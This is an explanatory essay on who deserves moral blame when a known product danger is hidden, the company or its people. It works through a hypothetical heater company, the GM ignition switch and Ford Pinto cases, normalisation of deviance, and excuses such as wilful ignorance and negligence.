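# Moral responsibility for hidden safety defects: the company or its people

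## What does it mean to be responsible for hiding a danger?

In moral philosophy and business ethics, a *buried defect* is a product defect that can injure or kill, and that people in a company (an incorporated business) know of, or have strong evidence of, but keep from users or regulators. Courts have rules for deciding who pays for the harm, but those rules don't settle who deserves blame. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether blame can fall on the company itself or only on the people in it.

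Suppose a company makes a small electric heater for bedrooms. In March a test engineer runs forty of them at full power for twelve hours. The plastic around a connector melts in three of them, and one of the three catches fire. She reports this to her manager. He knows that a better connector would add £2 to the cost of each heater and delay the launch until after the winter, so he files the failures under "outside normal use" and tells her the matter is closed. The heater goes on sale in the autumn. By December the company's lawyer has claims from two households whose heaters burned. She pays both on condition that they keep quiet, but nobody has shown her the tests. The chief executive reads a quarterly summary with one line about two settled fire claims and, some pages later, another about a connector change "deferred on cost". He asks about neither and signs a letter assuring retailers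 that the heater is safe. In January a third heater starts a fire in a flat, and the tenant dies.

None of the four fully knew both why the heater could catch fire and that it had done so in people's homes. The engineer and the manager knew only the cause, the lawyer knew only about the fires, and the chief executive knew a little about both.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

"The company was responsible for the tenant's death" can mean several things, so two people can argue about it while meaning different ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man is responsible for his passengers' safety. He drinks every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insists that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors find him sane, and so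 responsible for his actions. Courts find him legally responsible, and he is also morally responsible for the deaths. Hart also noticed that when people say of a living person "he was responsible for the loss", they normally mean that he caused it, while "he is responsible for it" passes judgment on him. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) distinguishes six concepts, compared with Hart's four. For a hidden defect, the important distinctions are between causing harm, having to answer for it, owing compensation and deserving blame.

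Something without a mind can be responsible for harm in the sense of causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down. Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher whose work is cited throughout the debate, uses a dog that has made a mess on the carpet. The dog caused the mess, but it did nothing morally wrong. The melted connector is responsible for the tenant's death in the same way, as is the cold night that made the tenant leave the heater on.

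To have to answer for something is to be the person others rightly go to for an explanation and a remedy. Pettit draws the contrast using the parent of a teenager. The neighbours take their complaint to the parent, who has to deal with it but may have done nothing wrong. A post in an organisation often brings the same burden. The chief executive would have to answer for the heater even if he had never heard any hint of trouble.

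Owing compensation is a form of *liability*, a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, which can exist without fault. Parents in some legal systems pay for damage their young children do, and an employer can owe money for an employee's negligence. So the dispute over blaming companies is not mainly about who compensates the victims. Manuel Velasquez, one of the firmest opponents of blaming companies, still accepts that a company should sometimes pay, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*. John Hasnas of Georgetown University similarly argued, at a conference covered in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, that a court can order a company to make restitution without first settling whether the company is a moral agent.

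The last sense of responsibility is *blameworthiness*, which means deserving blame for an act or an omission. It takes more than having caused the harm or owing money for it. The victims' resentment is then appropriate, and so is the culprit's remorse. When a spokesman announces that a company "takes full responsibility", he is usually conceding that it must answer for what happened, and perhaps that it will pay, but seldom that it deserves blame.

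### When does someone deserve blame?

Pettit's account has three conditions, and his frequent co-author Christian List uses a close variant of them. The agent must face a choice with something morally at stake, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have control over the choice. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) treats his versions as each necessary and together sufficient, so an agent who meets all of them is fit to blame if the choice was bad.

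All four people at the heater company faced a morally significant choice. The manager's choice is the clearest, since he could have paid for the connector, warned buyers or sent the report to senior management. The lawyer's is easier to miss because settling a claim is routine work, but a promise of silence about a fire directly affects whether the next household hears about it.

The four differ a good deal in the evidence they had. The manager had the test results. The shop assistant who sold the heater had no evidence of the defect. Her position resembles that of a car dealer described by Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, who told Wharton Magazine in 2017 that his local Volkswagen dealer knew nothing of the company's emissions cheating and was probably not morally responsible for it. The lawyer and the chief executive had some evidence, but neither knew that the connector could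 start a fire. List's condition, however, requires only the relevant information or "reasonable access" to it. The lawyer could have asked the engineers whether they had ever seen a heater burn, and the chief executive had both clues in one document. Their ignorance therefore does not automatically clear them, and how much it excuses them depends on what someone in their post ought to have asked.

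The engineer can argue in her defence that she had limited control. She cannot stop production or order a recall. She can go over her manager's head or write to the regulator, but she might lose her job. Aristotle counted coercion as an excuse, though on his view a person who acts under threat may still deserve some blame, only less than someone who acts freely. The conditions for responsibility can therefore be met in degrees, so that an agent who fails one completely is not to blame, and an agent who meets it only in part is less to blame.

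The control in question is control over one's own choice, which is less than control over the outcome. Suppose the chief executive would have buried the test results even if the manager had sent them up. The manager's silence then made no difference to whether the heater went on sale, but he still chose to stay silent. List warns against measuring responsibility purely by the difference each person made. When a vote passes by a wide margin, no single voter changes the result, so by that measure no voter would be responsible, even those who knew exactly what they were voting for.

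The three conditions do not explicitly require a body or a brain. List and Pettit think some companies meet them, as Peter French had argued earlier on somewhat different grounds.

### The defect and the silence

The heater company's people sold a dangerous heater and kept the danger secret. These two acts are easy to confuse, but we can separate them by changing the story.

In the first case, the connector fails through a slow chemical change that no test of the day could have detected, so nobody deserves blame for the fire. Whether the company should still pay is contested. Owen (1990), in *Products Liability*, leans towards leaving the loss from truly unknowable dangers with the consumer, because both sides made a fair bargain based on what anyone could know, but he concedes there are powerful arguments for the opposite rule.

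If the danger was easy to find and nobody looked, somebody was careless and is to blame for not looking. For example, the company might never have run a heater for longer than an hour, although anyone who makes bedroom heaters can guess that people fall asleep with them on.

In the story as first told, the engineer ran a good test and reported it properly. The designer who picked the connector may have made an honest mistake. The serious wrong begins later, when the manager closes the file.

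Owen argues that people need to know roughly what a product will do in order to decide sensibly whether to buy it and how to use it. A maker that hides a serious risk takes both decisions away from them, which in Owen's view disrespects their dignity as well as exposing them to harm. The tenant could have switched the heater off at bedtime or bought a different one. The third household could have learned of the danger from the first two, but the lawyer's settlements prevented that too. Owen considers false assurances of safety much worse than silence, even when the maker didn't know they were false but should have. On this view, the chief executive's letter was worse than his failure to ask questions.

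Two variations on the case suggest that hiding a defect is a further wrong, beyond selling the defective product. In the first, a fourth household's heater never burns. The household still ran a risk all winter that no one had mentioned, and it paid the price of a safe heater for an unsafe one. Owen counts that overpayment as a real loss. In the second, the heater has the same bad connector, but the company sells it for £2 less and warns in large letters that the connector can catch fire if the heater runs all night. Plenty of people would think this a poor thing to sell, and a regulator might well forbid it. But the buyers would know what they were getting, and as Owen observes, most consumers accept some trade between safety and price.

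*The Mirage of Product Safety* doubts that companies have a duty to make safe products, arguing that how safe is safe enough is a subjective judgment and so such a duty has no clear content. It still accepts an obligation not to produce "deceptively dangerous products", which it grounds in the ordinary duty of honest dealing. If that is right, we can conclude that hiding a defect is wrong without first agreeing on how much safety a company owes.

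An account based on honest dealing with customers leaves out the neighbour in the flat above, who never bought the heater, paid no inflated price and made no choice about how to use it. Her safety depended on what the people downstairs knew. Silence about the defect wronged her too, because it left the only people in a position to protect her unable to do so. This seems to describe the wrong better than unfairness in the sale does.

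Concealment also continues, whereas the company chose the connector only once. After March, the manager could have reopened the file in any week the heater stayed on sale, and each claim that reached the lawyer gave her another occasion to ask.

### The people and the company

*Individualism* is the view that only human beings can be blameworthy, so blaming a company is shorthand for blaming people in it. *Collectivism* is the view that a company can be blameworthy in its own right, in addition to its members. In assigning blame for the tenant's death, an individualist would consider only the people involved, such as the engineer, the manager, the lawyer and the chief executive. A collectivist may also blame the company. List goes further and allows that in extreme cases the company alone could be to blame.

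Individualists can make sense of ordinary talk of blaming companies. Amy Sepinwall, a colleague of Orts at Wharton, told Wharton Magazine that a company's name serves as a "placeholder". When we know that some people inside deserve blame but not who they are, we blame the company until we find out. This account fits the morning after the fire very well, but it fits less well if people still blame the company too after an inquiry has shown everyone what each of the four did.

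The modern dispute goes back about a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Max Weber argued in 1914 that groups cannot think or form intentions as groups, and in 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous", outraged at the idea of blaming one person for what another did. Lewis's complaint is a good objection to blaming the heater company's warehouse staff, but not to collectivism as defined above, which blames the company instead. In 1970 Joel Feinberg described a fault that might belong to a group but to none of its members. In his example, a philosophy department promises to supervise a student's thesis, the two professors who had agreed to do it leave, and the department has no arrangement for keeping its promise. French then made companies central to the subject, at first calling them moral persons and later,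 more modestly, moral actors. Velasquez answered in 1983 that a company's acts are the acts of the people who design and carry out its policies. Pettit and List rebuilt the collectivist case in the 2000s.

Blaming the company is compatible with blaming its people. French said so of the oil company BP and its managers after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and Pettit urged the same at the INSEAD conference. According to List, a member can share responsibility for what a company does by enacting its decisions, as the manager did, by authorising them, as directors and owners do, or by designing the organisation. Whoever arranged the heater company so that fire claims went to the lawyer and test failures went elsewhere belongs in the last group.

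Strictly defined, the individualist and collectivist views contradict each other, so they cannot both be correct, although Orts told Wharton Magazine that they can. The manager and the company can both deserve blame, but anyone who believes that both do is a collectivist.

Velasquez objects that blaming organisations lets individuals escape blame and weakens their reason to behave better next time. This may well be right as a prediction about prosecutors and newspapers, but that is a question for evidence. It would follow from the meaning of blame only if there were a fixed amount of blame for each death, so that blaming the company more meant blaming the manager less. Larry May and Michael Zimmerman disagree about how to judge the members of a group that does wrong, but both reject the idea that blame is fixed in this way. Zimmerman gives the example of a crowd pushing a boulder off a cliff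 onto a vehicle below, where adding another person does not make the others any less to blame.

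## How does a known defect stay hidden inside a company?

The tenant in the heater story died less than a year after the engineer's first test, but a defect can stay hidden for much longer. General Motors (GM), the American carmaker, began selling cars with a deadly ignition switch in 2002 and did not warn their owners until 2014. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to explain why the recall took so long, and federal prosecutors later brought a criminal case against the company. Valukas and the prosecutors agree about most of what happened but disagree about whether it was concealment.

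### The General Motors ignition switch

An ignition switch should hold the key in Run firmly enough that only a deliberate twist moves it. Engineers measure this resistance as torque. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the torque was too low, so a knee against the key ring, or a pothole when the key ring was heavy, could turn the key to Accessory. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash.

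GM patented the switch design in the late 1990s, hoping for a cheaper switch that failed less often, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Prototypes fell short of GM's torque specification, but Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it for production in 2002. Valukas told senators in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that DeGiorgio made this decision alone and that the people who later investigated the crashes did not learn of it until 2013.

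Complaints of stalling began almost as soon as the Cobalt went on sale. In November 2004 engineers took possible fixes to two committees, but nothing came of it, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. The following February GM sent its dealers a notice about the stalls, asking them to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. It sent nothing to the customers themselves, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). In March a presentation to a committee listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

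One cheap remedy was a new key. The old one had a slot for the key ring, which let the weight of the other keys swing to one side and pull on it. A small hole would have held the ring near the centre. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (September 2015), changing the head of the key would have cost less than a dollar a car, and GM rejected it. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing, the engineers had agreed in May 2005 to change the key and, later, to introduce a stronger switch. They did neither at the time. In June 2005 GM assured the public that the switch posed no safety concern, and the new key went into production only in 2009.

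In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a change that raised the switch's torque, but he did not change its part number. Engineers rely on part numbers to tell whether two components are the same. When GM's investigators later found that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but hardly ever in cars from 2008 on, they ruled out the switch because the records listed the same one for all the cars. They asked DeGiorgio more than once whether he had changed it, and he said no. He has maintained that he does not remember ordering the change.

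The engineers who handled the stalls in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that turning the key to Accessory also disabled the airbags. A state trooper made the connection in his report on a fatal Cobalt crash. A copy sat in GM's legal files for about six years, and only a legal assistant opened it in that time. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, asked GM about Cobalt airbags that had not inflated. GM's product investigators declined to take up the question, and it passed to an engineer who worked with the legal department. He kept a chart of the crashes, and Valukas found that little else happened until 2009.

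Prosecutors date GM's knowledge to the spring of 2012. By then staff investigating the airbag failures had learned that the switch could cause them, and had told some supervisors and lawyers. A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety (NHTSA 2014). GM gave notice on 7 February 2014, about 20 months after the prosecutors' date. In the meantime staff kept the airbag inquiry "offline", outside the company's regular recall process. At least twice, GM personnel assured NHTSA that the company dealt promptly with safety defects. GM dealers also kept selling used cars with the bad switch until about the spring of 2013, with GM certificates that the ignition system and keys met all safety standards.

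Valukas places the decisive discovery later, in 2013. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt on her 29th birthday, had sued GM, and an expert working for their lawyer took two switches apart and saw that they differed. GM's investigators now understood why older and newer cars behaved differently, but the company took another ten months to recall the cars. Both dates can be right. GM learned in 2013 why newer Cobalts were safe, but its staff already knew in 2012 that older ones might turn themselves off, and owners needed to know only that.

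GM's first recall covered about 700,000 cars, and by March 2014 the number had passed two million. GM later admitted in a settlement that it had failed to disclose the defect, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

### Why the death counts differ

By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, while news reports commonly give 124. The gap comes mostly from the rules for counting.

GM's own count of deaths was 13 in June 2014, and it covered people who died when an airbag failed to inflate. A congressman at the House hearing pointed out that GM had counted only one of the two people who died in the crash the state trooper investigated. The other, Natasha Weigel, was in the back seat, where the front airbags could not have helped her.

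The figure of 124 is the number of death claims accepted by a compensation fund that GM paid for and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran. His rules, reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), allowed claims for drivers, passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The claimant had to show that the switch was the "proximate cause" of the death, a standard legal test of how directly one event led to another. If an airbag had inflated, the claim failed, since the car must still have had power. Feinberg ignored any fault by the driver, including drinking and speeding.

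The figure of 124 deaths leaves out people whose families never filed or had lost the evidence, and it includes crashes in which a jury might have put much of the blame on the driver. It therefore isn't an estimate of everyone the switch killed, but it is still a better measure of the harm than a count limited to airbag failures. Counting only those failures repeats the mistake GM's engineers made in 2005, when they assumed that a stall on the road was harmless in itself.

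### A matter of convenience

Valukas traces much of the delay to the way GM classified the defect. The engineers reasoned that a driver whose engine had stalled could still steer and brake, with more effort, so they treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience". They then compared possible fixes by price and by how long each would take, which would have been reasonable for a minor fault. Because the paperwork described the stalls as an inconvenience, nobody had to decide that a dollar a car was too much to spend to save a life.

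GM and its critics could both describe the decision accurately because the engineers weighed cost against safety without classifying the problem as a safety issue. When GM announced Valukas's findings, it said he had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. A federal inspector general said that GM had turned down the cheaper key because of its cost.

Some people at GM saw the danger. In October 2005 an employee was driving a new Chevrolet Impala home when she hit a pothole and the engine cut out. Another car swerved around her. She emailed colleagues that it was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014, two days before the House hearing at which a congressman read her email aloud.

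The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of accepting the convenience story too easily and of leaving out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. A recall that Representative Diana DeGette cited at the hearing supports the complaint. She said that GM had recalled 15,000 vehicles of other models in June 2004 because they could stall. The recall shows that not everyone in the industry saw stalling as a mere convenience problem at the time, and that someone at GM could have corrected the label. It doesn't prove that the Cobalt engineers were lying, since they may not have known about it.

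GM's writing habits helped keep the defect from being labelled a safety problem. The February 2005 notice to dealers contained the word "stall", but the bulletin that followed in December did not. Steven Oakley, who worked on the bulletin, told Valukas's team that GM avoided the word because it suggested a safety problem, and so a recall. In 2008 GM trained some employees in which words to keep out of documents. *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, highlights the finding that a number of employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

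### Who knew what, and what speaking up cost

Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014) and that he could not identify who had made the decisions. Witnesses gave him two expressions that became popular with newspapers. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point outwards at somebody else. Aerossurance fairly objects that each phrase came from a single witness and that the report contains no evidence that the behaviour was common. The May 2005 plan, which the engineers agreed on and then did not carry out, is better evidence than either phrase.

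The facts about the switch were spread among people who could do little with them separately. DeGiorgio knew that he had changed it. The investigators knew that airbags were failing but didn't know about the change. In June 2006 five GM employees received an email mentioning the increased torque. Valukas's team interviewed those it could find, who mostly worked on warranty claims, and learned that they hadn't seen why the email mattered because they had never heard of the airbag failures.

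GM's lawyers had the crash files, but they took the cases one at a time. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet that summarised the report, lower-level lawyers approved a $5 million settlement for one victim while the general counsel, Michael Millikin, was unaware of the Cobalt lawsuits. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that juries might award punitive damages, extra money meant to punish, because the company had failed to fix the problem for so many years, but the engineers didn't work any faster. Valukas's team read the legal department's emails about the cases and found no sign that anyone had settled in order to hide the defect. The lawyer at the heater company wasn't trying to hide one either. A lawyer assigned to close a claim has done her job when she closes it, and whatever engineers might have learned from it stays in the file. Millikin told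 senators that he would now personally review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or took it to trial, and look for unresolved engineering questions.

People also had reasons to keep quiet. Oakley told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to press hard on safety because he thought his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. The committee's chairman connected this with Courtland Kelley, an employee who had raised concerns about a fuel line in an earlier Chevrolet and threatened to act as a whistleblower. If Oakley was right, punishing one person can be enough to silence the next. Dismissals after a scandal may have a similar effect. GM removed 15 people over the switch, and DeGette said a source close to the company had told her that staff were now more frightened for their jobs than before.

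### The man who did not recall the Pinto

Investigators like Valukas have to reconstruct what people were thinking from emails and interviews, but Dennis Gioia could describe his own thinking directly. He became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973, when the first reports of Pintos catching fire arrived, and later became a professor of management. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (1992) tried to explain why he had done nothing about the fires.

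Ford developed the Pinto in about 25 months, when the industry's average was 43, and limited it to $2,000 and 2,000 pounds. The fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper, as was usual at the time, and when another car hit the Pinto from behind, bolts on the axle housing could puncture the tank. Ford crash-tested eleven cars before the launch. Eight suffered dangerous ruptures, and the three that passed had each been modified to protect the tank. By then Ford had begun making the factory tooling, so changing the basic design would have been slow and expensive. No federal standard for rear-end crashes was in force yet.

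Gioia knew nothing of these tests when he took the job. He had protested against the Vietnam War and had told his friends that he was joining Ford to change it from the inside. He inherited about a hundred active recall campaigns, more than half of them over safety. To cope, he looked in incoming reports for either many similar failures or a cause he could trace directly. The Pinto reports, which described a few cars burning after what seemed to be slow collisions, had neither, so he filed them.

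Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator, twice came close to treating the Pinto fires as more than routine. One report included photographs of a Pinto in which several people had burned to death. The photographs disturbed him, but he didn't mark the case as special. Later he saw a burned Pinto at the depot where Ford kept wrecks for inspection, and he was so revolted that he put the car up for a preliminary recall review. His colleagues, who had not seen the wreck, wondered why he was raising a case with so little evidence. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

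People in Gioia's office then learned of the crash tests, and the group reconsidered. They compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found it was the worst, though not by much. Gioia again voted against a recall. He left Ford in 1975 and for years still thought the decision had been right. Later he decided he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

Gioia explains his behaviour through *scripts*. In psychology, a schema is a mental framework that helps people make sense of new information quickly. A script is a schema that also supplies the action, so a person who recognises a situation also knows what to do, as when a diner sits down in a restaurant and waits for a menu. Scripts save effort, and nobody could have done Gioia's job without them, but people following a script may not notice a case that doesn't match its cues. Gioia's script had him sort reports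 by frequency and cause, with no step for asking whether it was wrong to leave a car on the road. He also says that the script came to include how he felt. Early on he woke at night worrying that he had missed something, but within months muting his emotions had become part of doing the job well.

Most theories of ethical decision-making begin when a person notices a moral problem. Gioia doubts that people in organisations usually notice one. He remembers no strong ethical overtones to the Pinto decision at Ford while he was making it.

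There are reasons to doubt his explanation. He was writing almost twenty years after the events, about conduct that some of his students had condemned to his face, and his explanation is kinder to him than cowardice or ambition would be. He had also spent years studying scripts, which made him likely to see one in his own behavior. He admits most of this. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe himself failing to notice something. He can remember that the moral question did not strike him, but he can only infer why.

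Some details of Gioia's account are hard to explain as excuses, though. He owned a Pinto throughout the time he was handling the reports and sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had secretly believed it was a firetrap. His account is good evidence that a decent, well-informed person could vote twice to leave the cars on the road without feeling that he was hiding anything. It doesn't show whether his colleagues felt the same, or what the designers were thinking in 1970, before he arrived. It also doesn't settle whether a script excuses the person who follows it.

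The second vote fits Gioia's theory less well than the first. By then the group had stopped sorting reports by habit and was deliberately comparing cars using the crash data. He says that even the deliberate analysis in the first review relied on categories the group already had, and the same could be true of the second. But that would be a different failure from overlooking the danger, because the group had examined it and judged it ordinary.

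### The memo

The better-known version of the Pinto story comes from *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article by the journalist Mark Dowie. According to the article, Ford waited eight years to fix the car because a cost-benefit analysis that put a price on human life showed that the fix would cost more than it saved. Gioia repeats this story and takes the figures from Dowie. That part of his essay is second-hand, since he was not at Ford when the company designed the car.

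The figures are real. The memo set the cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each, about $137 million, against the value of the harm prevented:

- 180 deaths at $200,000 each, which is $36 million
- 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each, about $12 million
- 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, about $1.5 million

The benefits came to $49.5 million, so on these numbers the change cost nearly three times what it was worth.

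Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo was about fuel leaks when cars roll over, not rear-end collisions. Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, and sent it to NHTSA, which was considering a rule on such leaks. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales of cars and light trucks by the whole industry, while Dowie's own article puts the number of Pintos on the road at a little over two million. The $200,000 was NHTSA's estimate of what a death costs society. Many retellings wrongly describe the memo as comparing Ford's repair bill with the damages it expected to pay to victims.

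Schwartz also found that the death toll had been exaggerated. Dowie had written of at least 500 burn deaths, but NHTSA's investigators had found 27 people killed in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end collisions. The corrections have spread slowly. A columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, repeated the legend while writing about Toyota, and a Ford manager contacted him to point out Schwartz's article.

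None of this clears Ford. The crash tests took place, and evidence in a civil trial showed that managers declined to protect the tank partly because of cost. A 1971 company document recommended delaying better fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. In 1978 NHTSA determined that the Pinto was defective, and Ford recalled the cars. In 1980 a jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers. But the legend that executives looked at a price for human life and chose the money distorts how the harm came about. Gioia's colleagues were looking at a thin file and a table of similar cars.

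### When danger becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known since 1981 that the gas sometimes damaged the rubber rings sealing the joints, although the design had not allowed for any damage.

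Vaughan concluded that the managers behind the Challenger launch had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. When the first damaged O-ring came back, engineers studied it, worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. The next damaged ring then fell within what they had come to expect. When a worse one appeared, they studied that too and raised the limit. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The engineers recorded each small step and presented it at formal reviews.

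Scripts and normalisation can look alike from outside, since in both cases people stop reacting to a danger. Gioia's theory explains how one person under pressure can miss a warning, while Vaughan's explains how a group that reads every warning gradually changes what it counts as one. The second Pinto vote is closer to her account. The GM case has elements of both. DeGiorgio accepted a switch below specification, and then the engineers accepted stalling as a feature of the car and told reporters so. Every stall that ended with nothing worse than an annoyed driver at the roadside seemed to prove them right. But the people investigating the airbags, unlike the shuttle engineers, did not have the part's history in front of them.

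A group can stop seeing a danger even when some of its members still see it. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The woman in the Impala was also alarmed by something her colleagues had accepted.

### Hiding it on purpose

Valukas testified that a cover-up requires someone who understands that information concerns safety and deliberately conceals it. He found nobody at GM who had done that. By his definition, most of what went wrong could not have been a cover-up, because the convenience label and the scattered files kept people from seeing that they held safety information.

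After the spring of 2012, it is much harder to argue that GM's conduct falls outside the definition. Prosecutors say that GM staff knew the switch could disable airbags and had heard of deaths it might have caused. Those handling the recall delayed it until the company could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. On this account they meant to tell the public eventually, but that did not help anyone who bought a certified used car during the delay.

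DeGiorgio's conduct is harder to interpret. Leaving the part number unchanged hid the change from every later investigator, and his denials delayed them by years. But an engineer would give the same denials whether he had forgotten the change or was covering it up. Valukas did not see deliberate hiding in the emails he was asked about, but he had no chance to interview staff at Delphi, the supplier that made the switch. Taking an inquiry out of the regular recall process is stronger evidence of intent. It is hard to see why anyone would do that unless they recognised that the regular process would probably end in a recall.

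Rules about wording fall somewhere between deliberate concealment and honest oversight. At Ford in the 1970s, the legal office barred Gioia and his colleagues from using "problem" in public documents, including service bulletins, because it sounded like an admission of guilt, so they wrote "condition" instead. GM's training in 2008 gave staff the same substitute. An engineer who writes "condition" may not be hiding anything, and may soon stop thinking of the defect as a problem. But whoever wrote the rules knew that plain words could hurt the company in court, and chose to make dangers harder to write down before there was any particular danger to hide.

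## When is a person inside the company to blame?

GM's investigators could say that nobody had told them about the stronger switch, and Gioia could say that he had applied Ford's usual criteria for a recall. Both would be offering excuses, which admit that something bad happened but deny that the speaker deserves blame, or as much blame, for it. An excuse works if it shows that the speaker lacked a morally significant choice, evidence or control, since blame requires all three. People offer the same few excuses after almost every hidden defect, and some are much better than others.

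### "I did not know"

Ignorance often excuses people from blame. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of someone who punches what he thinks is a pillow and finds out too late that it was a person. The shop assistant who sold the heater is in a similar position. But whether ignorance excuses someone depends a good deal on how it came about.

Sarch, a legal philosopher, imagines the chief executive of a carmaker, CarCo, who suspects that his middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to raise the subject with him again, and to avoid discussing it with any engineer who might know. The managers are faking the tests, and he can truthfully say he did not know.

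Criminal lawyers call this *wilful ignorance*. On Sarch's definition, a person is wilfully ignorant of a fact if she seriously suspects that it is true, without being practically certain, and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out. She need not think it likely, since Sarch says that believing there is a 30 to 40 per cent chance can be enough. Someone who means to check but forgets is careless, but has not chosen to stay ignorant.

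American courts often let juries treat wilful ignorance as knowledge, on the ground that it is equally blameworthy. One practical reason is that people would otherwise have an incentive to profit from crimes while taking care not to learn about them. Sarch tests the claim of equal blame by comparing two people who differ only in that one knows the crucial fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. They must otherwise be alike because other differences also affect blame. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may deserve very little blame, even though she knows about it. A slightly lazy accountant might deserve the same amount, but it would be absurd to treat him as a knowing fraudster for that reason.

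The CarCo executive seems as bad as an otherwise identical executive who knew about the fraud. He thought there was a serious chance of fraud, he had an easy way to check, and he refused because the answer might have been inconvenient. But suppose another chief executive suspects a defect and declines to open a file because it would identify an employee who complained and was promised anonymity. She is also avoiding the truth on purpose, but for a respectable reason, so she seems less to blame than someone who read the file and went on selling. She would still be at fault if she didn't look for another way to check.

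Sarch thinks courts should treat wilful ignorance as knowledge only in some cases, because otherwise they would punish some people more than they deserve. Some courts do so only when people avoided the facts in order to have a defence later. Sarch rejects that test. CarCo's chief executive, for example, may simply have wanted the headquarters and never thought about a trial, but that hardly makes him less to blame.

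### Why carelessness is harder to blame

A *negligent* person, unlike a wilfully ignorant one, has not noticed the risk, though she should have. This makes negligence puzzling, because the thought "this could kill someone" never occurred to her, and it is hard to see how she could have controlled that.

Sometimes we can trace a person's failure to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame because he could have stopped drinking. Similarly, an engineer who skips the training on fire risks is to blame for missing a fire risk later if she could have foreseen that skipping it might lead to this kind of failure.

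Even without such a choice, a person's failure to notice a danger may show how little they care. Sarch describes a host who ought to realise that a salad dressing may contain seafood, but whose dislike of an allergic guest keeps her from thinking of it. She never decides to put the guest in danger, yet most people would blame her. Similarly, a manager who notices every threat to the launch date but no threats to customers reveals something about his priorities. But a conscientious person may miss a line in a report because she is tired. That doesn't show a lack of care, so she deserves only light blame, however terrible the result.

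Some people know all the facts but don't see that they are acting wrongly. Philosophers disagree about whether this excuses them, but it seems a much weaker excuse than not knowing the facts. A manager who knows that a heater may catch fire, but sees no reason to tell buyers, has the evidence he needs. If his failure to see the wrong excused him completely, employees whose workplace had made them callous would be less to blame for that very reason.

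### "I knew only part" and "it was not my job"

Knowledge of a defect is often scattered, as it was at GM. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* describes work by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, who point out that a group may be able to foresee a harm that none of its members could reasonably foresee. This can be a strong excuse for a member, and it applies to the GM employees who missed the significance of the 2006 email about the switch.

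For anyone else who knew only part of the story, blame depends on whether that part should have made them ask about the rest. Two fires in the same model of heater, for example, would make most people wonder about the heater. It also matters who kept the person from learning the rest. Sarch argues that keeping other people in the company ignorant can be as culpable as keeping oneself ignorant. If the heater company's manager hid the test results from the lawyer, that strengthens her excuse but makes his conduct look worse.

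The excuse "It was not my job" has some force too, because a company could not work if everyone checked everything, but the philosopher Christopher Kutz distrusts it. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses his example of Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Her research will probably be used in weapons, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as a contribution to the larger project, so she cannot coherently claim to be taking part only in lab work.

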